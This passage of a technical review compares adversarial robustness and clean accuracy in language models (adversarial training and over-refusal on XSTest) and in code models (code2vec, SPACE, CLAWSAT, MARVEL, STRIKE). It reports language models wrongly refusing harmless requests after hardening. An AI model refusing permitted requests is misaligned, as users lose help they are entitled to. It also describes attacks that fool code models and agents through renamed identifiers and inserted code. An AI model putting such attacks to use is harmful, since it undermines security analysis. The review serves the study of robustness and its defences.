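| DAT | 46.4% | 63.9% | 52.1% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 74.8% | 78.9% | 61.9% | 100% |
| Continuous | 54.4% | 78.7% | 60.7% | 93% |
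| MixAT | 38.8% | 77.8% | 61.9% | 75% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 77.3% | 58.4% | 18% |

Adversarial training lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 2.6 points. It lowered the share of harmless requests answered by 20 to 36 points, a drop that MMLU scores alone would not show. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are not, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

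The training objective helps explain the difference. Besides rewarding refusals, it penalises the model for departing from its original answers on a large collection of ordinary conversations. That protects general knowledge, but such conversations probably contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. The perturbation set may also be too wide. Hu and colleagues limit the number of search steps but not the length of the embedding shifts, so the shifted version of a harmful request may resemble a harmless one. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes the problem as refusals spreading beyond harmful requests.

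XSTest consists of cases chosen to be difficult, so a 20-point fall there does not mean that a chatbot refuses 20% more of its users' everyday requests. Both models are also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, where the fall may be different.

More varied training data improved robustness without increasing refusals. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts for each type of harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of XSTest requests answered stayed at about 40%. They also varied the weight on preserving the original answers. At settings where DAT answered nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was about as robust as earlier adversarial training methods, which means that much of those methods' refusal of harmless requests was avoidable.

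With another defence, circuit breakers, Llama3-8B answered 67.2% of the XSTest requests, slightly more than the original model. But the defence's training data included XSTest, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle new requests.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. Wrongful refusals ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Frequent refusals don't guarantee safety, since Airavata, the model with the highest rate, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. Several models rarely complied with harmful requests, whether they wrongly refused often or seldom. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy any one of them would lose if it were hardened.

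Refusals can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it has never learned to stop a harmful answer after starting one. The paper investigates whether adversarial training can teach a model to correct itself partway through such an answer.

Some recent methods train the model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, the model learns to consider dangerous interpretations of a request without letting them decide its response. It refused fewer harmless requests than an earlier reasoning-based method and was also more robust. *AdvChain* (2025) trains models on examples of reasoning that goes wrong and then recovers, including cases of unnecessary hesitation. The resulting models refused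 fewer harmless requests than conventionally safety-trained ones, with small changes in general ability:

| Model | Mathematics (Math-500) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before | 92.80% | 51.30% | 37.60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, after | 93.40% | 49.33% | 36.50% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 97.00% | 71.35% | 53.03% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 96.20% | 69.50% | 52.40% |

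Five of the six scores fell, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. The largest drops were on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so chance may account for part of those drops.

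## Does hardening cost accuracy in models of source code?

The first three studies to harden networks for code had different results. Yefet and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a network's F1 score for naming methods by 5 points. Bielik and Vechev saw accuracy at predicting types fall by about 1 point. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who also worked on method names, saw F1 rise in seven of eight comparisons. All three date from 2019 and 2020 and used networks far smaller than today's language models.

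### A loss when predicting method names

Yefet and colleagues tried several defences for code2vec. They trained the models on Java methods from 9,000 GitHub projects and tested them on methods from 300 others. They attacked each version by renaming one variable or adding an unused one. The table shows the clean F1 score and the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under an untargeted attack, where any wrong prediction counts as a success.

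| Defence | Clean F1 | Survived renaming | Survived an unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| None, vocabulary limited to 100,000 names | 98.99 | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Filter for unusual names | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.7% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Names hidden in training and testing | 90.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
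| Names hidden only in testing | 79.98 | 100% | 100% |

The survival figures differ from robust accuracy, because a network that never sees variable names also keeps its wrong answers. With names hidden in both training and testing, robust accuracy is therefore about 90%, the same as the clean score. It is at most 69% for adversarial training and at most 74% for the filter, which was tested against an attack that did not account for it. Hiding the names gave the most robustness but lowered F1 almost twice as much as adversarial training did.

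Hiding names only at test time lowered performance by 20 points, about twice as much as hiding them during training as well. So roughly half of that loss came from testing the network on inputs unlike its training data, rather than from losing the information in the names.

F1 gives partial credit when a predicted name contains some of the right words. Adversarial training lowered precision only to 98.09 but lowered recall to 92.96, so the network left out correct words more often than it added wrong ones.

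Adversarial fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy and still left it easy to attack. The researchers first trained the network normally, then made one more pass through the training data using only altered programs. The lack of unaltered programs in that last pass may explain the lost accuracy, but it doesn't explain the poor robustness.

The test set exaggerates all of these losses because it contains only methods that the original code2vec named correctly. Suppose the original names half of all methods correctly, and a hardened network gets 95% of those right and 5% of the others. The hardened network would score 95 on this test set, but over all methods it would be right 47.5 + 2.5 = 50% of the time, as often as the original. A fall from 100 to 94.98 could therefore occur without any loss of accuracy over all methods.

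The table includes a version of code2vec that the researchers retrained without a defence, using a vocabulary of 100,000 names. F1 fell by 1 point and the network became no more robust. Retraining alone therefore probably explains only a small part of the 5-point loss after adversarial training. But this comparison can't show how many new methods the hardened network would have named correctly.

code2vec may also be unusually fragile. Yefet and colleagues attacked two graph networks that choose the right variable for a gap in a C# program. Without any defence, one kept 58% of its correct predictions and the other 84%, compared with 6% for code2vec. Their task was easier, with at most five variables to choose from instead of about 200,000 method names. The researchers tested defences only on code2vec.

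### A small loss when predicting types

Bielik and Vechev trained networks to predict the types of variables, constants and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. They trained on 1,000 programs and tested on another 1,000, which gave more than 120,000 test predictions. They measured clean accuracy over all of these predictions, so a hardened network could score higher than a normally trained one.

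Their attacker can do much more than rename one variable. It can rename variables and fields, add function parameters, insert code that has no effect, or wrap an expression in a conditional that returns the same value either way. It can also replace constants, such as 2 with 7, which changes what the program does but not the correct type, since both constants are numbers.

For each example, training considered 20 altered versions per pass through the data, and testing considered 1,300. The table gives medians over three runs.

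| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, adversarial | Robust, standard | Robust, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% | 87.5% | 44.9% | 51.9% |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% | 87.1% | 52.4% | 55.1% |
| GCN | 82.6% | 81.9% | 49.1% | 49.3% |
| GNT | 89.3% | 88.3% | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| GGNN | 86.7% | 86.1% | 52.1% | 57.9% |

The first two networks read a program as a sequence, and the other three read it as a graph. Clean accuracy fell in all five, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Some of these drops are no larger than the variation between runs. But if rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of accuracy falling in all five networks would be only 1 in 32.

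The loss of accuracy is much smaller than the 8 points first lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but so is the gain in robustness. Robust accuracy rose by 0.2 to 7 points, whereas on CIFAR-10 it rose from almost nothing to more than 45%. Even the LSTM, which improved the most, got nearly half of the test items wrong under some alteration. These results therefore don't show that models of code can become highly robust with little loss of accuracy.

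### Abstaining and pruning the program graph

Bielik and Vechev attribute the small improvement to program length. A network that reads hundreds of lines to predict one type can change its answer when an attacker edits any of them. Their remedy adds three components to adversarial training.

First, the network may abstain. It has an extra output label for this, with probability $p_{\text{abstain}}(x)$, and a threshold $h$ determines when it answers:

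$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } 1 - p_{\text{abstain}}(x) \ge h,\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A network that gives "number" a probability of 0.6, "string" 0.1 and abstaining 0.3 answers "number" if $h = 0.6$ and abstains if $h = 0.9$. Being able to abstain makes robust training easier, because for difficult examples the network only has to learn to abstain on every altered version rather than find the right type.

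Second, the researchers remove parts of the program that the prediction does not need. They represent a program as a graph, with the nodes of its syntax tree as the graph's nodes. Edges join neighbouring parts of the tree, different uses of the same variable, and each return statement to its function. A graph network passes information along these edges, so a node can affect a prediction only if a path connects them. Write $\alpha(x)$ for the pruned graph and $|\alpha(x)|$ for its number of edges. The aim is to solve

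$$\min_{\alpha} \sum_{(x,y)} |\alpha(x)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(x,y)} L(f(\alpha(x)), y) \approx \sum_{(x,y)} L(f(x), y).$$

The method looks for the smallest graphs on which the network does about as well as before. Solving this directly would be difficult, so the method uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each node affects the prediction. It then solves an integer program (an optimisation problem with whole-number variables) to find the fewest edges that still connect every important node to the node whose type the network predicts. The solver took less than a second in all the experiments.

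For example, in `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)`, the name `parseInt` and the number of arguments are enough to predict that the result is a number. Once no path leads from `hex` to this prediction, renaming `hex` can't change it.

The pruning rule must also resist attack, or an edit elsewhere in the program could change which edges remain. It therefore depends only on the kind of edge and the kinds of node at its two ends, such as an identifier and an arithmetic expression. It does not use names or values, so renaming a variable never changes the pruning. The researchers alternate between pruning and adversarial training until the graphs stop shrinking.

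Third, they train several models in sequence. The first makes predictions only where its confidence is high, and they write these predictions into the program. The next model trains on the remaining items and can use those predictions. In `v = parseInt(...)`, the first model might predict that the call returns a number, and the second can learn that `v` has the same type. Each model has its own pruning rule, because different predictions depend on different parts of the program.

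Bielik and Vechev first set the abstention threshold so that the models should make no mistakes. Seven GNT models in sequence answered about 30% of the test items, with 99.93% accuracy and 99.98% robustness. The robustness figure is misleading because they count an abstention as a success, so a model that always abstained would have 100% robustness.

Their detailed results make it possible to calculate robust accuracy in the usual sense. Without an attack, the GNT models answered 29.3% of all items correctly, and 90% of these answers stayed correct under every alteration tried. Robust accuracy is therefore 0.293 × 0.90, or about 26%. For GGNN, it is 0.306 × 0.755, or about 23%.

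Abstentions don't affect the main comparison, because the researchers then added a final model that had to answer every remaining item:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGNN | Standard | 86.7% | 52.1% |
| GGNN | Adversarial only | 86.1% | 57.9% |
| GGNN | Full method | 87.7% | 67.0% |
| GNT | Standard | 89.3% | 47.4% |
| GNT | Adversarial only | 88.3% | 50.0% |
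| GNT | Full method | 86.6% | 62.3% |

On the same data and against the same attacker, the full method raised robust accuracy by 14.9 points over standard training for both GGNN and GNT. Clean accuracy rose by 1.0 point for GGNN but fell by 2.7 points for GNT.

Even the gain for GGNN may not come from robustness. The hardened system is a sequence of nine models with pruned graphs, while the standard one is a single model that takes the whole program as input. Pruning and the extra models might have raised clean accuracy without any adversarial training. The normally trained GNT was still 1.6 points more accurate than the hardened GGNN, so switching from the most accurate network to the most robust one would lower accuracy.

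### Gains when predicting method names

Ramakrishnan and colleagues hardened two kinds of network on four collections of code, which gives eight comparisons. Both networks predict a method's name. One reads a program as a list of tokens, and the other, code2seq, a successor to code2vec, reads paths through the syntax tree.

Adversarial training raised clean F1 in seven of eight comparisons, in one case from 28.9 to 36.2. In the eighth, F1 fell by 0.1, which is too little to count as a loss. Since the normally trained network scored 28.9 in one comparison, the test set must have included methods it got wrong, which left the adversarially trained network room to improve.

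Clean F1 rose nearly as much when the researchers searched only for the most damaging kind of edit and filled in the names at random, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding names that cause the network to make errors.

That result concerns accuracy on unaltered code, but the choice of method did affect robustness. In a later version of the study, published at the SANER conference in 2022 with Jordan Henkel as first author, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that robust training beat data augmentation in every evaluation. They also found that code2seq was harder to harden than the simpler network and had weaknesses the simpler one lacked. A more elaborate view of a program's structure therefore does not guarantee that a network will depend less on details an attacker can change.

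The 2022 version also tested the networks on code from sources other than the training data, and the robust networks did better. This is useful evidence about ordinary accuracy, since developers usually apply a model to projects it has never seen. However, the robust networks were not clearly better when moved to a different programming language.

### Training language models on placeholder names

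More recently, Shen and colleagues studied small language models that summarise code in one sentence. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary code, on code with placeholders such as `var0` instead of the original names, or on an equal mix of the two. They then tested each version on code with original names, placeholders, or misleading names taken from an unrelated program. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches the programmer's description.

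| Model | Names in training | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeBERT | Placeholders | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5 | Placeholders | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5 | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
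| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Placeholders | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training only on placeholders lowered the score on ordinary code by 1.0 to 1.8 points and raised the score on code with misleading names by 3.3 to 4.0 points. With mixed training, the score on ordinary code changed by less than a point, and the models handled placeholders about as well as those trained only on placeholders. But the score on misleading names rose by only 0.5 to 0.9 points. As with random augmentation, the models learned to work without names but still relied on them when they were present.

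The misleading names came from randomly chosen programs, so a search for the most damaging names would probably have lowered these scores further. A summary also gets a higher ROUGE-L score for repeating the programmer's words, which often appear in the original names. Some of the loss on ordinary code may therefore reflect different wording rather than a poorer understanding of the program.

### Do current models still rely on names?

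Larger models often do well without meaningful names but still make mistakes when the names are misleading. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked seven small open models to predict the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions, and compared the results with those of 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Shen and colleagues tested larger but older models on several tasks. In one, the model saw code with misleading names taken from another program and had to choose between a description of the code and a description of that other program.

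| Model and task | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, predicting output | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B, predicting output | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Students, predicting output | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, choosing a description | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, choosing a description | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
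| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, completing code | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, predicting a type | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |

Neutral names changed these models' accuracy by about 3 points at most. Misleading names lowered it by 11 to 29 points in every task except type prediction. That task included only variables whose type was clear from the nearby code, and the researchers renamed only the variable whose type the model had to predict.

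A misleading name can override the code. In one of the completion problems, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the start of a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers. The model completed it correctly with the original or neutral names. When they renamed the function `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code to count the even and odd numbers, although the existing line still divided the sum of the list by its length.

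Misleading names affected the students much less than they affected the two models. The most experienced students, a small group, did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original ones (40.5%). The models' scores are averages over 21 prompts, some of which deliberately made the task harder, for example by limiting the answer to 50 tokens. The changes between naming conditions are therefore more informative than the comparison of models with people. The other five models in Le and colleagues' study got no more than 16% right even with the original names, which is too low to say much about how they use names.

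Much stronger models are also vulnerable. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, asked AI agents to find a security flaw in a codebase and write an input that triggers it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the Codex coding agent, succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code. Renaming identifiers cut this to 30.0%, inserting unused code to 46.7%, and removing comments to 53.3%.

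The choice of names mattered here too. New names that another AI model had chosen to suit their context did more damage than names produced by a fixed rule. The agents could read the code but not run it, so they had no easy way to check what a misleadingly named function did. An agent that can run the code might be affected less.

Models also differ in how much they depend on names. In tests by Spiess and colleagues, random renaming hurt GPT-5.2 far more than Gemini 3 Pro. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that a model can be robust with one agent program or codebase and the most fragile model tested with another. Those tests used random edits, so a deliberate attacker could do more harm.

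A model that depends on names may be more sensitive to some kinds of edit than to others. Adding a single unused variable overturned 77% of code2vec's correct predictions. By contrast, the agents in *Capture the Flags* (2026), which solve hacking puzzles, coped well with inserted code. They struggled when an obfuscation tool disguised the whole program, and combinations of simpler edits reduced their performance more than single edits did.

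None of these tests of large models involved adversarial training, so they measure how fragile the models are but not how much accuracy they would lose through hardening. Some did try to reduce the dependence on names without changing a model's weights. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol how the code had been altered and let it rewrite the code before looking for the flaw. This recovered an average of 25.9 points for a group of simple edits that included renaming, but only 3.5 points for restructuring that developers routinely do, such as moving repeated code into a shared function.

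Shen and colleagues tried something similar with the older models. They either warned each model that the names might be wrong and asked it to replace them with placeholders before summarising the code, or showed it examples of renamed code with correct summaries. Scores on ordinary code barely changed, and several scores on misleadingly named code improved. In these experiments, a warning in the prompt reduced accuracy less than training on placeholders did, but no prompt fully removed the effect of misleading names.

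## Can a code model become more robust and more accurate at once?

Several methods have made code models both harder to fool and more accurate on ordinary programs. But much of the accuracy gain comes from extra or more varied training, not from searching for edits that fool the model, and some of the gains were smaller when other researchers repeated the experiments.

### Shifting only the identifiers

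SPACE, the method from *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, shifts only the embeddings of identifiers. Li and colleagues use FreeLB to find the most damaging shifts.

They tested SPACE on C functions, some of which contain a security flaw that the model has to detect. The models were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two small language models for code. GraphCodeBERT also uses information about how data flows between variables. They attacked the models with ALERT, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*. ALERT uses a language model to suggest new variable names that suit the context, then uses a genetic algorithm to find a combination that changes the attacked model's answer.

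| Training | CodeBERT, clean accuracy | GraphCodeBERT, clean accuracy | Correct GraphCodeBERT answers overturned by ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.08% | 64.06% | 76.95% |
| Randomly edited copies of programs | 63.25% | 63.47% | 75.91% |
| Random shifts, identifiers only | 64.57% | 65.08% | 69.54% |
| Worst-case shifts, all tokens | 64.85% | 64.45% | 73.53% |
| Worst-case shifts, identifiers only (SPACE) | 66.01% | 66.12% | 65.89% |

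SPACE's worst-case shifts of identifiers raised CodeBERT's accuracy by 3.9 points, while random shifts of the same identifiers raised it by 2.5. For GraphCodeBERT, the gains were 2.1 and 1.0 points. So about half to two thirds of the gain did not depend on finding the worst shift. The choice of tokens also affected robustness, since random shifts of identifiers protected GraphCodeBERT better than worst-case shifts of all tokens.

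GraphCodeBERT was still easy to attack after training with SPACE. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of correct answers that stayed correct under the ALERT attack gives a robust accuracy of about 15% for the standard model and 23% with SPACE. A classifier that always predicted the more common of the two labels would score at least 50% on both clean and robust accuracy.

SPACE also helped on two other tasks. In code search, where a model ranks programs by how well they match a description, SPACE raised CodeBERT's average score across six programming languages from 69.3 to 70.2. On programs the researchers had altered in advance, the score rose from 63.8 to 68.3. On questions about Python code, F1 rose from 31.56 to 34.38.

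SPACE did less well in a later comparison on the same collection of C functions, *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The standard CodeBERT was already 64.39% accurate, and SPACE raised this only to 64.57%. GraphCodeBERT again gained 2.1 points, while a third model, UniXcoder, lost 0.4. With 2,732 functions in the test set, an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so differences of a point or two between single runs could easily be due to chance.

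### Attacking after each pass through the data

Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, changed both how a model learns from unlabelled code and when it meets adversarial examples. The first part builds on ContraCode, an earlier method of contrastive pre-training. ContraCode teaches a network to give a program and a randomly edited version of it similar internal representations, and to keep these apart from the representations of other programs. If $z$ represents a program, $z'$ its edited version and $z_k$ the candidates in the batch (including $z'$), the loss is

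$$-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z,z')/t)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(z,z_k)/t)},$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how closely two representations point in the same direction, and $t$ sets how sharply the loss separates them.

In a hypothetical batch with $t = 0.5$, a program has a similarity of 0.9 to its own edited version and of 0.5 and 0.1 to two other programs, which gives a loss of 0.50. If an attacker finds a new variable name that lowers the first similarity to 0.4, the loss rises to 1.02. CLAWSAT's pre-training, called CLAW, searches for such names and adds the resulting programs as a third version of each example, alongside the original and the random edit.

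The second part is staggered adversarial training. In each pass through the labelled data, the network first trains on all the unaltered batches. Each batch is then attacked in turn, and the network trains on the altered copy. The table gives F1 scores for summarising Python and Java methods with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens one after another. The attack changes one place in each program.

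| Pre-training | Training on the task | Python, clean | Python, attacked | Java, clean | Java, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 33.33 | 26.16 | 38.42 | 29.89 |
| None | Adversarial | 33.03 | 32.20 | 37.81 | 34.86 |
| ContraCode | Standard | 36.28 | 28.97 | 41.37 | 33.01 |
| ContraCode | Staggered | 41.01 | 39.80 | 41.27 | 38.14 |
| CLAW | Standard | 36.57 | 29.97 | 41.23 | 33.53 |
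| CLAW | Adversarial | 32.97 | 32.65 | 38.86 | 36.10 |
| CLAW | Staggered (CLAWSAT) | 42.12 | 40.70 | 41.77 | 38.80 |

On Python, ordinary adversarial training lowered CLAW's clean F1 by 3.6 points, and staggered training raised it by 5.6. Clean F1 can therefore fall or rise with the same data, network and pre-training, depending on how the altered programs are added during training.

Most of the gain comes from the staggered schedule, which added 4.7 points to ContraCode on Python without any adversarial pre-training. Replacing ContraCode with CLAW added another 1.1. On Java, the schedule left ContraCode's clean score almost unchanged, and the full method beat the best baseline by only 0.4 points. CLAWSAT also beat ContraCode by 1.1 points at completing Python code and by 0.5 at detecting Java clones. With a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, CLAWSAT's gain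 in clean score over standard training on Python summaries was 1.0 point instead of 5.6.

Ordinary adversarial training may lose accuracy because it overwrites what the network learned in pre-training. With this training, CLAW's clean F1 on Python fell to 32.97, about the same as the 33.03 of an adversarially trained network with no pre-training. Jia and colleagues also found that the weights moved farther from their pre-trained values with adversarial training (a distance of 323) than with standard training (208) or the staggered schedule (233).

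The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because Jia and colleagues report two different clean F1 scores for ContraCode with adversarial training on Python. One table gives 32.80, which implies a loss of 3.5 points, and another gives 35.88, which implies a loss of 0.4.

The comparison also gives the staggered schedule an advantage. All the networks made ten passes through the labelled data, but the staggered ones also trained on an attacked copy of every batch, so they received twice as many updates as the standard networks. Jia and colleagues write that ten passes were enough for practical convergence, which makes it less likely that the standard networks stopped too early. But they did not test a network that received the same number of updates as the staggered ones on randomly edited copies, so the Python gain could come from more varied training data alone.

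### Two networks that learn from each other

MARVEL, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, starts with two copies of a network. One trains on ordinary code. The other trains on code whose identifier embeddings carry random noise, with more noise on the names that the network pays most attention to. A few gradient steps then make the noise more damaging. Each copy learns from the correct labels and from the other's predictions. If $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities that the noisy and clean copies assign to the possible labels, the noisy copy minimises

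$$(1-\alpha)\,L_a + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_c \,\|\, p_a),$$

where $L_a$ is its ordinary loss and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The clean copy minimises the mirror image of this expression. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the labels count for 70% of the loss. After training, a new classifier combines the internal representations of both copies into one answer.

Wang and colleagues compared MARVEL with SPACE and with CREAM, a 2023 method that processes a program's identifiers separately from the rest of the code and is designed to remove their misleading influence. The table shows clean accuracy averaged over five datasets, and attack success averaged over the same datasets and three attacks, including ALERT.

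| Model | Hardening | Clean accuracy | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | None | 84.9% | 58.9% |
| CodeBERT | SPACE | 85.7% | 60.2% |
| CodeBERT | CREAM | 87.4% | 44.9% |
| CodeBERT | MARVEL | 84.5% | 30.2% |
| UniXcoder | None | 86.9% | 55.8% |
| UniXcoder | SPACE | 85.8% | 62.8% |
| UniXcoder | CREAM | 87.3% | 42.1% |
| UniXcoder | MARVEL | 86.7% | 28.6% |

MARVEL gave the most protection with almost no average loss of accuracy. With GraphCodeBERT included, clean accuracy rose in six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, fell in eight and stayed the same in one, with changes between −1.5 and +3.0 points. The paper's summary reports changes within 2.43%, a narrower range than in its own results. SPACE made the models slightly easier to attack on average, contrary to Li and colleagues' findings. Wang and colleagues had to adapt SPACE to new models and datasets,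 and they acknowledge that errors in the adaptation could have affected the comparison.

CREAM is the clearest case here of a gain in both robustness and accuracy. About two thirds of CodeBERT's average accuracy gain comes from identifying who wrote each program, a task with only 132 test programs, where a gain of 8.3 points means 11 more correct answers. But accuracy also rose from 97.06% to 99.14% in classifying 15,000 Java programs by the problem they solve, which is too large a change to attribute to a small test set.

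With CodeBERT, MARVEL reduced accuracy on the same Java programs from 97.06% to 95.59%, but raised accuracy under the most damaging of the three attacks from about 39% to about 79%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger datasets needed more training.

Part of MARVEL's accuracy comes from using two networks instead of one. On the authorship task, the researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These are averages over the three models:

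| Version | Clean accuracy | Correct answers overturned by ALERT |
|---|---|---|
| One network, standard training | 81.8% | 48.4% |
| One network, adversarial noise | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| Two networks, both on ordinary code | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| MARVEL | 83.1% | 16.4% |
| MARVEL's clean copy alone | 84.1% | 30.1% |

Adversarial noise lowered a single network's accuracy by 6 points. MARVEL was more accurate than one standard network, but no more accurate than two networks that learned from each other without any noise. This suggests that MARVEL's hardening barely reduced accuracy on this task, not that robustness improved it. MARVEL's clean copy, which learned about noise only through the other copy's predictions and never trained on noisy code, was both more accurate and harder to fool than the standard network. However, the test set had only 132 programs, so each one changes a single model's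 accuracy by 0.76 points.

MARVEL still has this trade-off, since robustness improved and clean accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues increased $\alpha$. Its training and prediction also take about four times as long as usual and need twice the memory.

MARVEL's robustness figures may be too high, because MARVEL also adds random noise when it classifies new programs. All three attacks choose their edits based on how the model's scores change. If the noise changes from one query to the next, it could lead the search to worse edits without making the model much more reliable. An attack that averaged the scores over many queries would test this.

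Other defences clean up the input and leave the model's weights unchanged. CodeDenoise, which Wang and colleagues cite, is meant to remove misleading details from a program while the model is in use. If the clean-up changes only 5% of ordinary programs, clean accuracy can fall by at most 5 points, because the model answers the other 95% exactly as before. A defence that rewrites every program has no such limit. Clean-up can also raise clean accuracy if the original names were misleading.

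### Training on attacked programs

The methods above mostly work on embeddings. Gao and Wang (2023), in *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, returned to real code edits and developed a theoretical basis for adversarial training against them. Their training method made every model they evaluated more robust to both existing attacks and a stronger one they developed.

An elementary argument shows why adversarial training can work even though programs change in whole steps. Let $x^*$ be the altered program with the highest loss, and suppose no other version has an equally high loss. A small enough change to the weights leaves $x^*$ in first place, so near the current weights

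$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) = L(\theta, x^*, y),$$

and both sides have the same gradient. A small step that reduces the loss on $x^*$ therefore reduces the worst-case loss. The weights have to vary continuously, but the programs do not. The argument fails if the search misses $x^*$. If the worst version has a loss of 2.0 and the search returns one with a loss of 1.9, training on the second may leave the first as it was. And even when the worst-case loss falls, accuracy on unaltered programs may go either way.

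The most recent results come from *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its attack, STRIKE, uses a language model to insert harmless code, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements. It then renames identifiers one by one. In vulnerability detection, STRIKE made an average of 98.5% of correct answers wrong across three small models, compared with 50% to 76% for the ALERT attack. Duan and colleagues could compile and test about 88% of the programs, and more than 98% of the altered versions of those programs behaved like the originals.

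They also used the altered programs to make the models more robust. They split the test set into two halves, attacked the first half, added the resulting programs to the original training data and fine-tuned the models. They report no noticeable loss of performance on unaltered programs, either from this fine-tuning or from fine-tuning on programs from BeamAttack, an earlier attack that only renames identifiers. The three models' scores for summarising code rose from 18.75, 19.68 and 20.40 to 18.91, 19.70 and 20.45.

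These results are weaker evidence than they seem. In vulnerability detection, the hardened models trained on altered versions of about 1,400 labelled functions that the standard models never saw, which added 6% to the original training set. The extra labels might have hidden a small loss in accuracy. The robustness test was also lenient, because Duan and colleagues did not search for new edits that would fool the hardened models. They attacked the second half of the test set, kept the altered programs that succeeded, and measured how many of these the hardened models got right.

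### Edits that training did not include

Hardening is much more useful if it also protects against edits the model wasn't trained on. The STRIKE experiments partly test this, because some of the attacks used for training only rename identifiers, while STRIKE also changes a program's structure. In vulnerability detection, models fine-tuned on STRIKE's own programs classified 68.6% of the second-half STRIKE programs correctly. Models fine-tuned on ALERT's renamed programs classified 50.8% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

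Training on renaming attacks carried over better in clone detection, where models trained on the output of two attacks that only rename identifiers classified 75.1% and 77.7% of STRIKE's programs correctly. This may be because STRIKE still relies heavily on renaming. When Duan and colleagues removed the renaming stage, STRIKE's average success rate against CodeBERT fell from 77.0% to 28.9%, while removing all the structural edits lowered it only to 63.0%.

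CLAWSAT shows that accuracy and robustness can carry over differently. Jia and colleagues repeated the staggered training on Python with inserted code only, without replacing any names or values:

| Altered programs in task training | Clean F1 | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLAW with standard training) | 36.57 | 29.97 |
| Insertions only | 40.5 to 41.4 | 34.9 to 35.2 |
| Replacements only | 41.5 to 42.7 | 39.8 to 40.5 |
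| Both | 41.7 to 42.3 | 40.4 to 40.8 |

The ranges cover different choices of edit during pre-training. Training on insertions alone produced most of the gain in clean accuracy but only about half of the gain under attack. If the network became more accurate by learning to rely less on misleading names, insertions should have helped much less. The result fits better with a general benefit from varied training programs, but this is an inference because the experiment did not include random edits for comparison.

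### Why the studies disagree

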